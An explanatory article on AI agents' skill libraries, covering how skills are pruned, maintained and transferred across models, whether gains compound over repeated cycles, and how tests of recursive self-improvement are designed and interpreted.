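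Testing this strictly can exclude good additions. When Giampieri submitted four additions known to be good, Cortex kept only two. It kept none of 20 useless and 5 harmful ones, but the agent never opened the useless ones or two of the harmful ones. The agent tried the other three mostly on tasks that it already failed, so the tests couldn't show the harm. Cortex also never deletes text unless it has recorded the agent using it. This protects rarely used skills, but a useless skill that the agent never opens can stay in the library indefinitely.

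Even a careful comparison with and without a skill can mislead. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, point out that a skill can make no difference for two opposite reasons:

| Agent without the skill | Agent with the skill | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Keep the skill |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Delete it, because the model no longer needs it |
| Fails | Fails | Repair it, because the model still lacks the ability |

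A rule based only on the gain can't distinguish between the last two rows. Wang, Yao and colleagues generated a test task for each of 1,251 skills and ran four models on each task with and without the skill. They applied a published rule that deletes a skill if it changes the score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each model, the rule deleted more than half of the skills in the last row.

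Their alternative deletes a skill only if the model scores at least 0.8 without it and the skill helps some other model on the same task. Without the second condition, a high score may only mean that the task was easy. To compare the two rules fairly, they used one task to decide what to delete and a second to check whether the model still lacked the ability. The published rule deleted 45% of the skills in the last row and the alternative deleted 14%, but this check involved only 29 decisions.

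Deleting a skill that doesn't help does little harm at first. When Wang, Yao and colleagues tested both deletion rules on a separate benchmark, neither caused a detectable loss, while deleting every skill lowered performance by 19.1 points. The harm comes later, because nobody will repair a deleted skill. A skill may also fail on one hard task and still help on easier ones. The alternative rule also wrongly deletes some skills that would improve a score already above 0.8.

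### Contracts between skills

When skills in a library build on one another, deleting or changing one can break others. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) gives each skill a contract that states what must be true before it runs, what it does, what it produces, how to check the result, and how it is known to fail. For the secretary's `match_people`, the contract might require two lists of tidied addresses as input and specify a list of matches as output. SkillOps can then detect that `match_people` depends on `tidy` and can't directly use the output of a skill that produces untidied addresses.

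Between tasks, SkillOps merges skills with identical code, repairs those that often fail, and adds missing checks and conversions. It deletes a rarely useful skill only if the library also contains a duplicate, so it would keep the only skill for preparing annual accounts. However, it can miss two skills that do the same job with different code.

Song and colleagues tested SkillOps on the household chores of ALFWorld, using GPT-4o-mini, with libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills. As the libraries grew, the share of defective skills rose from 15% to 90%. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

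| Agent | 200 skills | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOps | 79.5 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 80.5 |
| Language model ranks skills and plans | 51.0 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 49.4 |
| Skills found by text search | 43.4 | 37.5 | 34.6 | 35.9 |

The table makes SkillOps look better than it is. SkillOps received the correct details for each action, such as which object to pick up, but the other agents didn't. When Song and colleagues gave the planning agent the same details, it completed 70.6% of tasks with 200 skills, which cuts SkillOps's lead from 28.5 points to 8.9. Also, only 229 of the skills were real. The rest were deliberately damaged copies, whose faults may be easier to detect than those that build up in a real library.

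These results are only weak evidence that a library's size in itself does much harm. Without any maintenance, the planning agent lost less than two points as its library grew tenfold. Removing maintenance from SkillOps lowered its score by 7.6 points at both 200 and 1,000 skills, but the drop should have been larger at 1,000 if clutter were the main problem. Most of SkillOps's success depends on how it uses the contracts to plan each task. Without that step, it completed only 15.7% of tasks. When seven other agents received a library SkillOps had cleaned, one didn't improve and the others gained between 0.5 and 2.9 points.

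Contracts can also cover a skill's assumptions about the outside world, such as a software package's version or an online service's address. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, which extracts these assumptions from a skill's text and checks whether they still hold. A failed check shows which part to repair, so the developer has less reason to delete the whole skill. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed. With the best model, it detected 76% of known breakages, so about a quarter of broken skills would stay in the library unnoticed.

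## Do gains build on each other over repeated cycles?

Even an agent with a well-kept library may gain less from each cycle than from the one before. Over repeated cycles, the library can get deeper, the agent can solve a larger share of tasks, and the cost per task can fall, but one of these changes doesn't imply the others.

Suppose the club secretary's agent builds `match_people` on top of `tidy`, so its library is now two layers deep. If the agent could already match two lists by writing all the code itself, it solves no more tasks than before, but it does less work each time it matches lists. If nobody needs to match two lists, the library is deeper, but the agent solves no more tasks and does no less work.

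The number of skills is an even poorer guide. When *Selm* practised on spreadsheets, its library doubled from 5 skills to 10 in the first round, but accuracy stayed at 17.5%. In the second round, Selm added only two skills and marked down four weak ones, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. Repeated revision can also give the agent more to read each time it uses a skill. In *SkillZip* (2026), five rounds of revision made skills about five times as long on average.

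### A simple model of gains

Suppose the first cycle adds *g* percentage points to the share of tasks solved, and each later cycle adds *r* times as much as the one before. After *n* cycles, the total gain is

g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

when *r* is not 1. These are the results for a first gain of 10 points:

| *r* | Gains in the first five cycles | Total after five | If the cycles continue |
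|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6 | 19.4 | The total never passes 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 | 41.0 | The total approaches 100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | Each cycle adds 10 more |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 | 74.4 | Gains accelerate until the tasks run out |

Learning that compounds has an *r* of at least 1. But an agent with an *r* of 0.9 could still improve greatly, so the difference between 0.5 and 0.9 matters more in practice than the one between 0.9 and 1.

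*r* is also hard to measure over a few cycles. On a test of 100 tasks, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 5 points, and the difference between two such scores by about 7. An error of 7 points is most of a 10-point gain, and *r* is affected by the errors in two gains because it is their ratio.

Even an accurate value of *r* wouldn't show why the gains continued, because steadily adding unrelated skills can also give an *r* of 1.

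### What raises and lowers the ratio

Building skills out of other skills can raise *r*. *SCAFFOLD* gives an example from a shopping website. In the first cycle, the agent learned to click on a piece of text and to type in a field. In the second, it combined such steps into a skill for searching and filtering products. In the third, it used that skill to build one that buys the cheapest item in a category. In the fourth, it wrote a skill that repeats the purchase for a whole shopping list. Each new skill could be short because earlier skills carried out most of its steps.

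Skills can also make harder tasks solvable. DreamCoder, for example, found its sorting program only after it had learned a function for the *n*th largest number. Solutions to those harder tasks then contain new patterns to extract.

Other effects lower *r*. Shared patterns run out, because an agent can discover each one, such as `tidy`, only once. Retrieval gets harder as similar skills accumulate. And if the agent revises a skill badly, the fault can remain in every later version.

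Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, measured this last effect in an extreme case. They had six models rewrite expert-written skills 30 times in a row, with instructions to find and fix problems but no tasks or results to learn from. Each model then used its own rewritten skills on 87 tasks. On average, the pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after 30.

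To find out what the skills had lost, Guo and colleagues split each expert-written original into separate items, such as a command or a rule. They also had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the original. After 30 rewrites, the skills still contained 84.2% of the original items that appeared in all ten of the model's own versions, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. Rewriting therefore kept mostly what the model already knew and lost much of what it needed the skill for. Putting the lost items back reversed most of the drop in the pass rate.

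A normal sleep phase should do less damage because it has records of real attempts to check against. But the experiment shows how a series of apparent improvements can make a library worse.

### Five cycles of SCAFFOLD

SCAFFOLD provides the best evidence that a library can keep helping after the first few cycles. In each cycle, the agent attempts tasks on websites and groups its successful attempts at similar tasks. It proposes a new skill only if at least two attempts support it, and the new skill can call any earlier one. Every second cycle, the system shortens the library by merging, rewriting and deleting skills, guided by description length. At the end of each cycle, it also trains the base model on the successful attempts.

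On WebArena, SCAFFOLD was still improving when its run ended at cycle five. Agent Workflow Memory and SkillWeaver, which store skills in a single layer, levelled off near cycle two. SkillRL, which has two layers and also trains the weights, levelled off after cycle three.

Over the same five cycles, the average depth of SCAFFOLD's skills rose from 1.05 layers to 2.71. With compaction, the library held 181 skills, and 64% of them served two or more tasks. Without compaction, it grew to about 470 skills, and only about 21% served two or more tasks.

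Removing parts of the system shows how much each contributed to the final score:

| Version | WebArena tasks solved after five cycles |
|---|---|
| SkillWeaver | 29.1% |
| Weight training but no library | 30.4% |
| Library but no weight training | 34.7% |
| Skills can't call other skills | 36.4% |
| No compaction | 39.6% |
| Full SCAFFOLD | 42.7% |

In *SCAFFOLD*, depth and compaction helped much more in combination with weight training. When the parts were added one at a time, letting skills call each other added 2.1 points before weight training, whereas removing that ability from the full system lowered the score by 6.3 points. Compaction added 3.1 points with weight training, but the published scores imply that it added only 0.7 without weight training. Most agents with skill libraries don't train their weights, so they may gain less from a deep, compact library than SCAFFOLD did.

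The results don't establish that the improvement compounds, although the paper describes it that way. A system with an *r* of 0.8 would also still be improving at cycle five. The scores in the table all come from the end of the run, so they don't show which part of the system kept the gains from levelling off. SCAFFOLD separates training websites from test websites only on another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, where it solved 43.5% of held-out tasks and SkillRL solved 26.3%. That is good evidence of transfer, but the cycle-by-cycle curve is for WebArena, where the agent may have practised on the tasks used to test it.

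### Gains that shrink

*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites a skill after a failure, or creates a new one, and then tries the question again. On 788 training questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, its score rose from 30.8% on the first attempt to 54.5% after three more rounds. The first round brought the largest gain, and each later round brought less. According to the paper, this is because early skills cover large gaps, while later ones mostly overlap with skills the agent already has.

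Repeated attempts could also explain the gains more simply, since each round retried the same questions with feedback from a judge that had the correct answers. If each retry fixed 13% of the questions that were still wrong, the score would rise by 9.0, 7.8 and 6.8 points, from 30.8% to 54.4%, almost exactly as reported. The gains would shrink only because fewer wrong answers remained, and this could happen even if nothing learned from one question helped with another.

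The learned skills transferred to 342 held-out questions, where the agent scored 38.7%, compared with 17.9% for a version that could use skills but not improve or add to them. But this is a single score from the end of training, so we can't calculate *r* for new tasks from it. On GAIA, a more varied set of questions, retries raised the training score from 65.1% to 91.6%, but most of the skills improved in training were never used in the test.

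*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) followed the process for longer, with up to ten rounds in each of 42 runs. In each round, the agent attempted about 40 practice tasks, and the same model then proposed edits to a single skill. The new version replaced the old one unless it scored lower on validation tasks.

In the first four rounds, 38 of the 167 proposed versions (23%) set a new best score, compared with 17 of the 221 (8%) proposed later. But 6 of the 11 improved skills that Liu, Su and colleagues finally selected came from rounds 6 to 9, so stopping after four rounds would have missed more than half of them.

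Chance alone can produce a similar pattern. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what happens if no new version is any better than the original and scores differ only by independent random error. The expected number of new bests among *N* versions is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

For ten rounds, that is about two new bests, 64% of them in the first four rounds. The real runs averaged 1.3 new bests, 69% of them in the first four rounds, so the number and timing of new bests are poor evidence of learning.

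The size of the gains and the results on separate test tasks are better evidence. Nine of the 11 selected skills improved the test score, and with GPT-5.5 the gain on spreadsheets was 35.6 points. But some late improvements were tiny. GPT-5.5's best skill for answering search questions appeared in round 9, and it beat the round 1 version by only two questions out of 200 on the validation set.

More rounds don't guarantee progress on a particular task either. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026), an agent revised its skills over 35 rounds of computer tasks. It succeeded at making an image's background transparent in only two rounds, although the system had accepted several edits meant to help.

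The clearest figures for shrinking gains come from a system without a skill library of this kind. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that ECG-RSI, which revises how it produces its own training data, gained 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on outside benchmarks in three successive rounds, giving an *r* of 0.23 and then 0.13. Over the same rounds, its error rate on the data it used for feedback fell from 39.6% to 21.3%, so a developer who tracked only that error rate could have missed how little the last round improved the benchmark results.

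### Cheaper without being more capable

In *SkillDroid*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured cost over a long sequence of phone tasks, such as setting an alarm or deleting a contact. The first time SkillDroid succeeds at a task, a language model chooses every tap. The system then saves the sequence of taps, with blanks for details such as the time of the alarm, and can repeat it for similar requests without calling the model.

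The library-learning agent and a plain agent that kept nothing between tasks were tested on the same sequence of 150 tasks, covering 15 types in five phases. Both agents used GPT-4o-mini.

| Phase | SkillDroid's model calls per task | Plain agent's calls | Saving | SkillDroid's success | Plain agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 9.2 | 9.4 | 2% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| New details | 6.5 | 9.4 | 31% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
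| New wording | 6.5 | 11.0 | 41% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Some disturbances | 5.2 | 12.9 | 60% | 80.0% | 56.7% |
| Mixed wording | 4.2 | 12.6 | 67% | 91.1% | 44.4% |

SkillDroid's calls per task, averaged over ten tasks at a time, fell from about 10 to 3, while its success rate changed little. Calls can keep falling without skills building on each other, because the system only needs to store sequences for more of the 15 task types and replace those that fail. Its skills don't call one another. SkillDroid can save a sequence only after the model has succeeded once, so it never learned to create a contact, which it failed to do in all 13 attempts.

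The reduction in calls also has a limit, since the number of calls can't fall below zero. An agent that needs fewer calls per task could use the rest to practise harder tasks, which might raise *r*, but SkillDroid doesn't do this.

SkillDroid's growing lead in success rate is harder to interpret, because part of it comes from the plain agent's decline rather than from new skills. Chen, Sun and colleagues attribute that decline to harder wording and disturbances. But their figures imply that on requests with familiar wording and new details, the plain agent succeeded on 24 of 30 in the second phase and only 3 of 13 later. Wording can't explain that drop, and the disturbances affected only 10 tasks. A different mix of tasks or a change in the simulated phone might explain it.

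### Why a score out of 100 can mislead

An agent that solves 90% of its tasks can gain at most 10 more points. An agent that starts at 50% and halves its failures in every cycle would score 75%, then 87.5%, then 93.8%. Measured in points, each gain is half the previous one, so *r* is 0.5, even though the agent removes the same proportion of its failures each time.

The spread of task difficulty can also distort the curve. Suppose difficulty follows a bell curve, and an agent starts at the easy end and improves by one standard deviation per cycle. It would score about 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%, with gains of 14, 34, 34 and 14 points. Its steady progress would look like acceleration followed by levelling off.

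The same curve can hide a real slowdown in the agent's improvement. If the second improvement were only 0.6 standard deviations, the agent's score would still rise by about 19 points, more than the 14 points from the first. Researchers could reduce this problem by including enough hard tasks that no version of the agent scores near 100%, and by reporting results separately for each difficulty level.

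The multi-cycle experiments are also short, and they differ in what they kept fixed:

| Work | Length | Same tasks throughout? | Same computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SCAFFOLD* | 5 cycles | Yes, on WebArena | Same number of cycles and same limit of 30 actions per task for every method |
| *Memento-Skills* | First attempt and 3 more rounds | Yes, the same questions | No, retries add attempts |
| Chen, Sun and colleagues | 150 tasks in 5 phases | No, wording and conditions changed | Same limit of 20 steps per task |
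| Liu, Su and colleagues | Up to 10 rounds | Yes, the same validation tasks | Same budget of rounds and practice attempts |
| Guo and colleagues | 30 rewrites without feedback | Yes | Same rewriting procedure each time |

DreamProver only compared a single pass with repeated cycles, and ASPIRE varied the number of practice tasks rather than the number of cycles, so neither gives a value for *r*.

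### A test for compounding

A better way to test for compounding is what Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test, which compares earlier and later versions of the "improver", their word for whatever produces the changes to a system. A researcher gives both improvers identical copies of a system and the same budget, then tests the results on tasks that weren't used to choose the changes. If the later improver produces the better system, the process of improvement has itself improved. Evidence of compounding requires repeating the test over several cycles to see whether the later improver's advantage grows.

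The ordinary record of a run can't replace this test, because the system and its improver change together. Gains can shrink as scores approach 100% even while the improver gets better, and they can grow when an unchanged improver reaches a stage where progress is easy. Running more cycles doesn't show whether the improver itself is getting better.

Few researchers have tested whether gains build on each other. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claim the system got better at making improvements, 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 start an earlier and a later version from the same point with the same budget. Only 20 of the 90 studies repeated the whole process and tested the results, so one lucky run could explain the gains in most of the studies.

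Swap tests have had mixed results so far. In MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a system, and an updated improver added 7.2 points to an identical copy. Sivia, which works on skills, also got better results from a learned method of updating a skill than from its initial method. But in AIDE², an improver the system had discovered finished at 0.780 and one designed by people finished at 0.782, a result its developers called inconclusive. These tests show at most that one improver beat another, and don't show that the advantage keeps growing.

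The strongest claim comes from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A hyperagent is a program with one part that solves tasks and another that modifies the whole program, including itself. The language model inside it doesn't change. During its runs, the program added a lasting memory and a way of tracking its own performance. Hyperagents developed on paper review and robotics were then better at producing agents for grading mathematics.

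Chen, Zhu and Zheng, whose search ended on 17 October, didn't count this as a swap test because the part that solves tasks moved to the new domain along with the part that makes changes. The 3 November version of *Hyperagents* largely answers that objection by reporting that the part that makes changes accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also write that improvements from one setting can compound with further improvement in another, but they acknowledge that they haven't established self-accelerating improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), which describes another self-improving system, also leaves faster gains per cycle to future work.

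A skill library needs a slightly different test, because the library both improves and helps the agent find the next improvement. A researcher could give an agent the same new tasks twice with the same budget, once with its library from cycle one and once with its library from cycle four. The researcher would then add each set of newly learned skills to a separate copy of the cycle-four library and compare the two copies on held-out tasks. Both copies would contain all the older skills, so any difference beyond chance would come from what the agent learned in the new cycle.

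If the agent learned more with the cycle-four library, its earlier skills helped it learn. Repeating the comparison with later libraries would show whether that advantage lasts or grows. None of the library experiments above includes such a test, although it need not take much compute for a small model. SCAFFOLD's full five-cycle run on WebArena took about 36 hours on eight GPUs.

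## Does a library keep its value when the model changes?

A library may take years to build, but developers usually replace the base model much sooner. The stored skills add to the new model's own progress if it can use them, but the library no longer adds anything once the model can do everything in it unaided. Some skills may even hinder the new model, and the developer then has to rebuild or drop them.

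Suppose the club secretary's agent completes 50 of 100 tasks without its library and 65 with it, and a new base model completes 70 without it. If the new model completes 85 with the library, the library still adds 15 tasks. If it completes 70, the library is redundant, and if it completes 66, the library does harm. All three scores are higher than the old 65, so the secretary also has to run the new model without the library to know whether the library still helps.

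### A library of ARC programs

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's version of DreamCoder for the ARC puzzles started with dozens of hand-written operations. Eric Pang's 2025 ARC system, which was inspired by DreamCoder, started with an empty library and used a language model, xAI's Grok 4, to write programs in Python.

For each puzzle, the system runs every program in its library on the puzzle's examples and scores how close each one comes. It picks two programs, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in Grok 4's context along with their mistakes. Grok 4 then writes new programs, and the system adds the best one to the library. Unlike DreamCoder, the system stores whole programs and doesn't look for shared parts. It also keeps the best attempt at a puzzle even if it is wrong.

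One pass through 1,000 public training puzzles produced 538 programs. For the other puzzles, the calls to Grok 4 timed out or returned invalid programs. The system then went through the test puzzles twice, writing five programs per puzzle each time. It solved 77.1% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original benchmark, and 26.0% in ARC-AGI-2, a harder 2025 version whose puzzles combine more rules.

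### Did the library produce the gain?

The table compares Pang's system with Grok 4 alone, using Pang's figures as reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). It also includes Jeremy Berman's system, released the same month and described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. Berman's system also uses Grok 4, but it writes solutions in English and treats each puzzle separately, without a library.

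| System | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 alone | 66.7% | $1.01 | 16.0% |
| Pang's system, with a library | 77.1% | $2.56 | 26.0% |
| Berman's system, no library | 79.6% | $8.42 | 29.4% |

Pang's system beat Grok 4 alone by about 10 points on both benchmarks. But besides using a library, it wrote ten programs per puzzle, tested them on the examples and gave Grok 4 feedback on mistakes. Berman's system, which also tests and revises its solutions, scored slightly higher without reusing anything from other puzzles, so a library wasn't necessary for a gain of this size. The library may have reduced the cost of the search, since Pang's system cost less than a third as much per puzzle as Berman's, but the two systems differ in other ways.

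The library's role is even less clear in the second pass through the test puzzles. By then, the library contained the system's first attempts at the same puzzles, and these would often have been among the closest matches. Improving a first attempt is self-correction, as in LEGO-Prover, and doesn't require anything learned from another puzzle.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' report on that year's competition, attributes much of the progress to such "refinement loops", which repeatedly test and revise a solution to a single puzzle. One loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

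Pang's reported experiments compared models, prompts and ways of selecting programs. They did not include a run with the same ten programs per puzzle but no programs from other puzzles, which would isolate the library's contribution.

### General models overtake it

Pang's lead over general models lasted only a few months. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle, compared with $3.97 for Pang's system. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 68.8% by February 2026.

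ARC Prize's *Results* page for November 2026 lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Even Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, scores 42.4%. The library added at most about 10 points to Grok 4's score, and the best general model's score has since risen by about 80 points.

GPT-6.2 fails only about 4% of the puzzles, so Pang's 538 programs can no longer add much accuracy. At most, they might help it solve the puzzles it already solves more cheaply. These scores don't show what a new model could do with the programs.

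ARC is also an unfavourable case for a library. Its puzzles depend on general ideas such as symmetry, counting and objects, which a better model is likely to learn anyway. The training puzzles are public, so newer models may have learned from the same material as the library. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own colour code (3 for green, for example) in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They can't say how much familiarity raises scores.

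### Moving skills to other models

Direct tests of transfer between models are more informative. In *SKILLGEN*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) had each of six models produce a skill for each of four benchmarks, then gave each skill to the other five models, for a total of 120 comparisons on 100 held-out tasks each. The skill did not lower the score in 70% of comparisons, and raised it by more than 5 points in 42%.

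The 70% figure is generous because it includes comparisons where SkillGen had rejected the skill for not helping enough in its own tests. The other models ran those tasks with no skill, which counts as no harm. In the remaining 30% of comparisons (36 of them), the score fell. Each comparison covers only 100 tasks, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 on four weaker models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3 Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 3. The skills OpenSkill built from documentation, code repositories and web pages helped the weaker models without any changes, as did skills made with Memento-Skills. With skills from a third method, AutoSkill, the models did worse than with no skills.

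Poor skills would explain AutoSkill's results more simply than Yan and colleagues' conclusion that the skills are too closely tied to the model that wrote them. The skills didn't help Opus 4.6 either, which scored 24.7% with them and 25.5% with no skill. When GPT-5.2 used AutoSkill to write skills for itself, its score fell from 25.0% to 11.2%. A transfer test therefore has to measure how much the skills help the model that wrote them. Otherwise, a bad skill can look like one that doesn't transfer.

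Developers often want an expensive model to write skills for a cheaper one, and many tests transfer skills this way. *SkillAdam* (2026) gives skills developed with GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4-mini. In *SkillCommit* (2026), skills from GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-35B raised the accuracy of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 20.8 and 26.3 points. *Skill Transfer* (2026) rewrites a strong model's skills so that a weaker one can follow them. Some tests don't change the model. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved skills between different agent programs that all ran GPT-5.5.

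These results provide little evidence about upgrades, because a strong model has less to gain from a weaker model's skills than a weaker model has from a strong one's.

### Moving skills to stronger models

The best evidence that skills can help a stronger model comes from *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026). Its system, Recuris, developed a package of skills with a mid-sized model, then gave it to models not used in its development. On τ²-Retail, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 58.3 to 76.1, a gain of 17.8 points (95% confidence interval about 12 to 24).

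But larger models didn't always benefit. On the same benchmark, the smallest model gained 13.4 points while three larger ones showed no measurable gain. On another benchmark, SkillFlow, the smallest model gained nothing and the two largest open models gained 16.6 and 13.5 points. The paper's explanation is that the SkillFlow package contains procedures, which help any model that can carry them out. The customer-service package mostly contains reminders about what to check and when a request is still unfinished, so it helps only models that tend to forget those things.

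A stronger model may also follow advice it would be better off ignoring. *WikiSkill* (2026) describes skills developed with the very small Qwen-3.5-4B that included rules such as keeping Python commands to a single line. The rules helped the small model avoid errors, but they kept Gemini-3.5-Flash from writing complete scripts. Even so, skills from another model often helped more than skills a model had developed for itself.

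The same problem can arise when a single model improves. In *SkillForge* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained while using a skill library. Some skills that helped early in training later interfered with its work, mostly because they held it to a rigid procedure. The paper calls this "delayed obsolescence". It could also affect an agent that keeps its old library after an upgrade, although the experiments cover only this one model size.

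Skills drawn from several models may be less tied to one model's weaknesses. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 73.1% accuracy with skills based on the combined records of several models, compared with 36.0–59.4% with skills based on one model's records. But the combined records were also more varied, so the gain may not come from removing model-specific habits.

These tests show that a library can help a stronger model, but none involved upgrading a working agent's model to its direct successor. The results also vary too much to predict how much of its value a library will keep. SimSkill's traffic library likewise helped some models and not others.

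### What can't a better model know?

How long an item stays useful probably depends on what it contains. The secretary's library might hold three kinds of material:

| Material | Example | Likely effect of a better model |
|---|---|---|
| General know-how | How to tidy an email address | The model can do it unaided |
| Workarounds for a model's weaknesses | Read a long list ten names at a time | The advice becomes unnecessary and may slow the agent down |
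| Local facts | In this club's ticket codes, "aB3" and "ab3" are different tickets | The agent still needs the fact |

Many publicly shared skills may contain general know-how that current models already have. Wang, Yao and colleagues cite an evaluation of 49 public skills for software engineering, 39 of which didn't raise the agent's pass rate. For 24 of those 39, the agent passed every task with or without the skill, so some of the tasks may have been too easy for a skill to help. In Wang, Yao and colleagues' own experiments, models differed in which skills they could do without, so a developer has to test the library again after each model upgrade.

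A more capable model still can't work out a private convention that appears nowhere in its training data or its context. This is why notes about one repository's conventions helped so much in Giampieri's test of Cortex. A better model might find such facts faster by reading the code or asking someone, but it would still have to find them. Notes that record them stay accurate across model changes, until the club or the repository itself changes.

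Even local facts may not stay usable when the model changes. Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* with 48 invented histories. The answers to the test questions were random codes, so no model could know them from training. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each summarised the histories in notes and then answered questions from the other's notes. One model scored 9.9 points higher than it did with its own notes, and the other scored 13.3 points lower.

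The quality of the notes probably explains most of this. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept 64.5%. When the models instead recorded facts in a fixed format, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", switching to the other model's records changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the inherited notes until the new model performed at least 90% as well as it did with its own fresh notes. Rewriting the old notes without the original history failed in all 48 cases. With the history, repair succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one direction of transfer. This is another reason to keep the raw logs, which a new model can use to recover facts that its predecessor left out.

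A new model that rewrites an old library without the logs could make it worse. It could delete the local facts and keep the general advice it no longer needs, like the models that revised skills without feedback in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

Changing the software that finds notes can also cause losses. Systems such as Voyager retrieve skills by comparing embeddings, and embeddings from different models aren't compatible. When Goyal and Ray upgraded the embedding model and converted the whole store, accuracy rose by 11.9 points. When they converted only half of it, accuracy rose by only 5.0 points, and no error message appeared.

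The two language models are small and similar in size, so the experiment shows what can happen when one model uses another's notes, but it doesn't measure the effect of a real upgrade. A closer test of an upgrade would give a much stronger model a library of both local facts and general know-how, then remove each kind in turn.

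## Could accumulated skills speed up AI progress?

Suppose a thousand clubs each had an agent like the secretary's. Once one agent had written a helper for tidying addresses, the other 999 could copy it. On a much larger scale, sharing of this kind might speed up AI progress itself. The argument has five premises:

1. Agents together gain experience faster than any person.
2. Developers can copy what one agent learns to all the others.
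3. What agents learn on some tasks helps with other tasks.
4. The gains don't level off as experience accumulates.
5. The skills include those of AI research.

AI research has to be on the list because agents that learned only accounting could become excellent accountants without producing better AI.

### Three routes from experience to better AI

An agent is a continual learner if it keeps receiving lasting updates after its release. Early forms already exist, such as an agent that saves a skill file and reads it the next day. A more effective learner would learn more from each experience without damaging its older abilities. AI companies have a clear reason to build one, because it would do better at work that people learn through practice, including AI research.

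Agents' experience can lead to better AI in three ways. A library of skills can help an agent do research while its base model stays the same. An agent can also rewrite its scaffold, the program that controls when the base model is called, what goes in its context and which tools it can use. Finally, a developer can train the model on the agents' experience, which changes its weights.

A library probably can't do everything that training can. If a model's training data ended a century ago, training it on modern physics would probably improve its scientific ideas more than putting millions of tokens of modern physics in its context, because models have trouble using many interrelated new facts from their context at once. But AI can advance a long way without a breakthrough in continual learning, since companies can also keep improving their models before release.

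### Do agents gain experience faster than people?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. Companies train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, up to about a million times as much. But models also seem to need far more data than people do to learn the same things. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed thousands of times as much data.

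Bigger models wouldn't close this gap. A standard formula for a language model's prediction error is

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Published estimates put α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. If a developer divides a fixed amount of computation between N and D in the best way, the middle term is β/α, or 0.82, times the last term. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term, so the last term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error. That would cut the data required by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel puts the factor at about ten and the gap between models and people at thousands to millions.

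A commenter on Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* replies that a large group of agents could still learn faster than a person. If the group needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person but has 10,000 copies collecting it, it learns ten times as fast, provided the copies don't all have the same experiences. The commenter accepts that this wouldn't work for every skill, such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Year-long experiments are a milder case, because running more at once doesn't make any finish sooner.

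The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a related calculation in reply to Patel's June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, or about 3,300 lifetimes. An AI that learned as efficiently as the best people, using no more computation per experience than a brain does, would therefore end such a run far ahead of any person. The advantage shrinks if efficient learning takes much more computation per experience.

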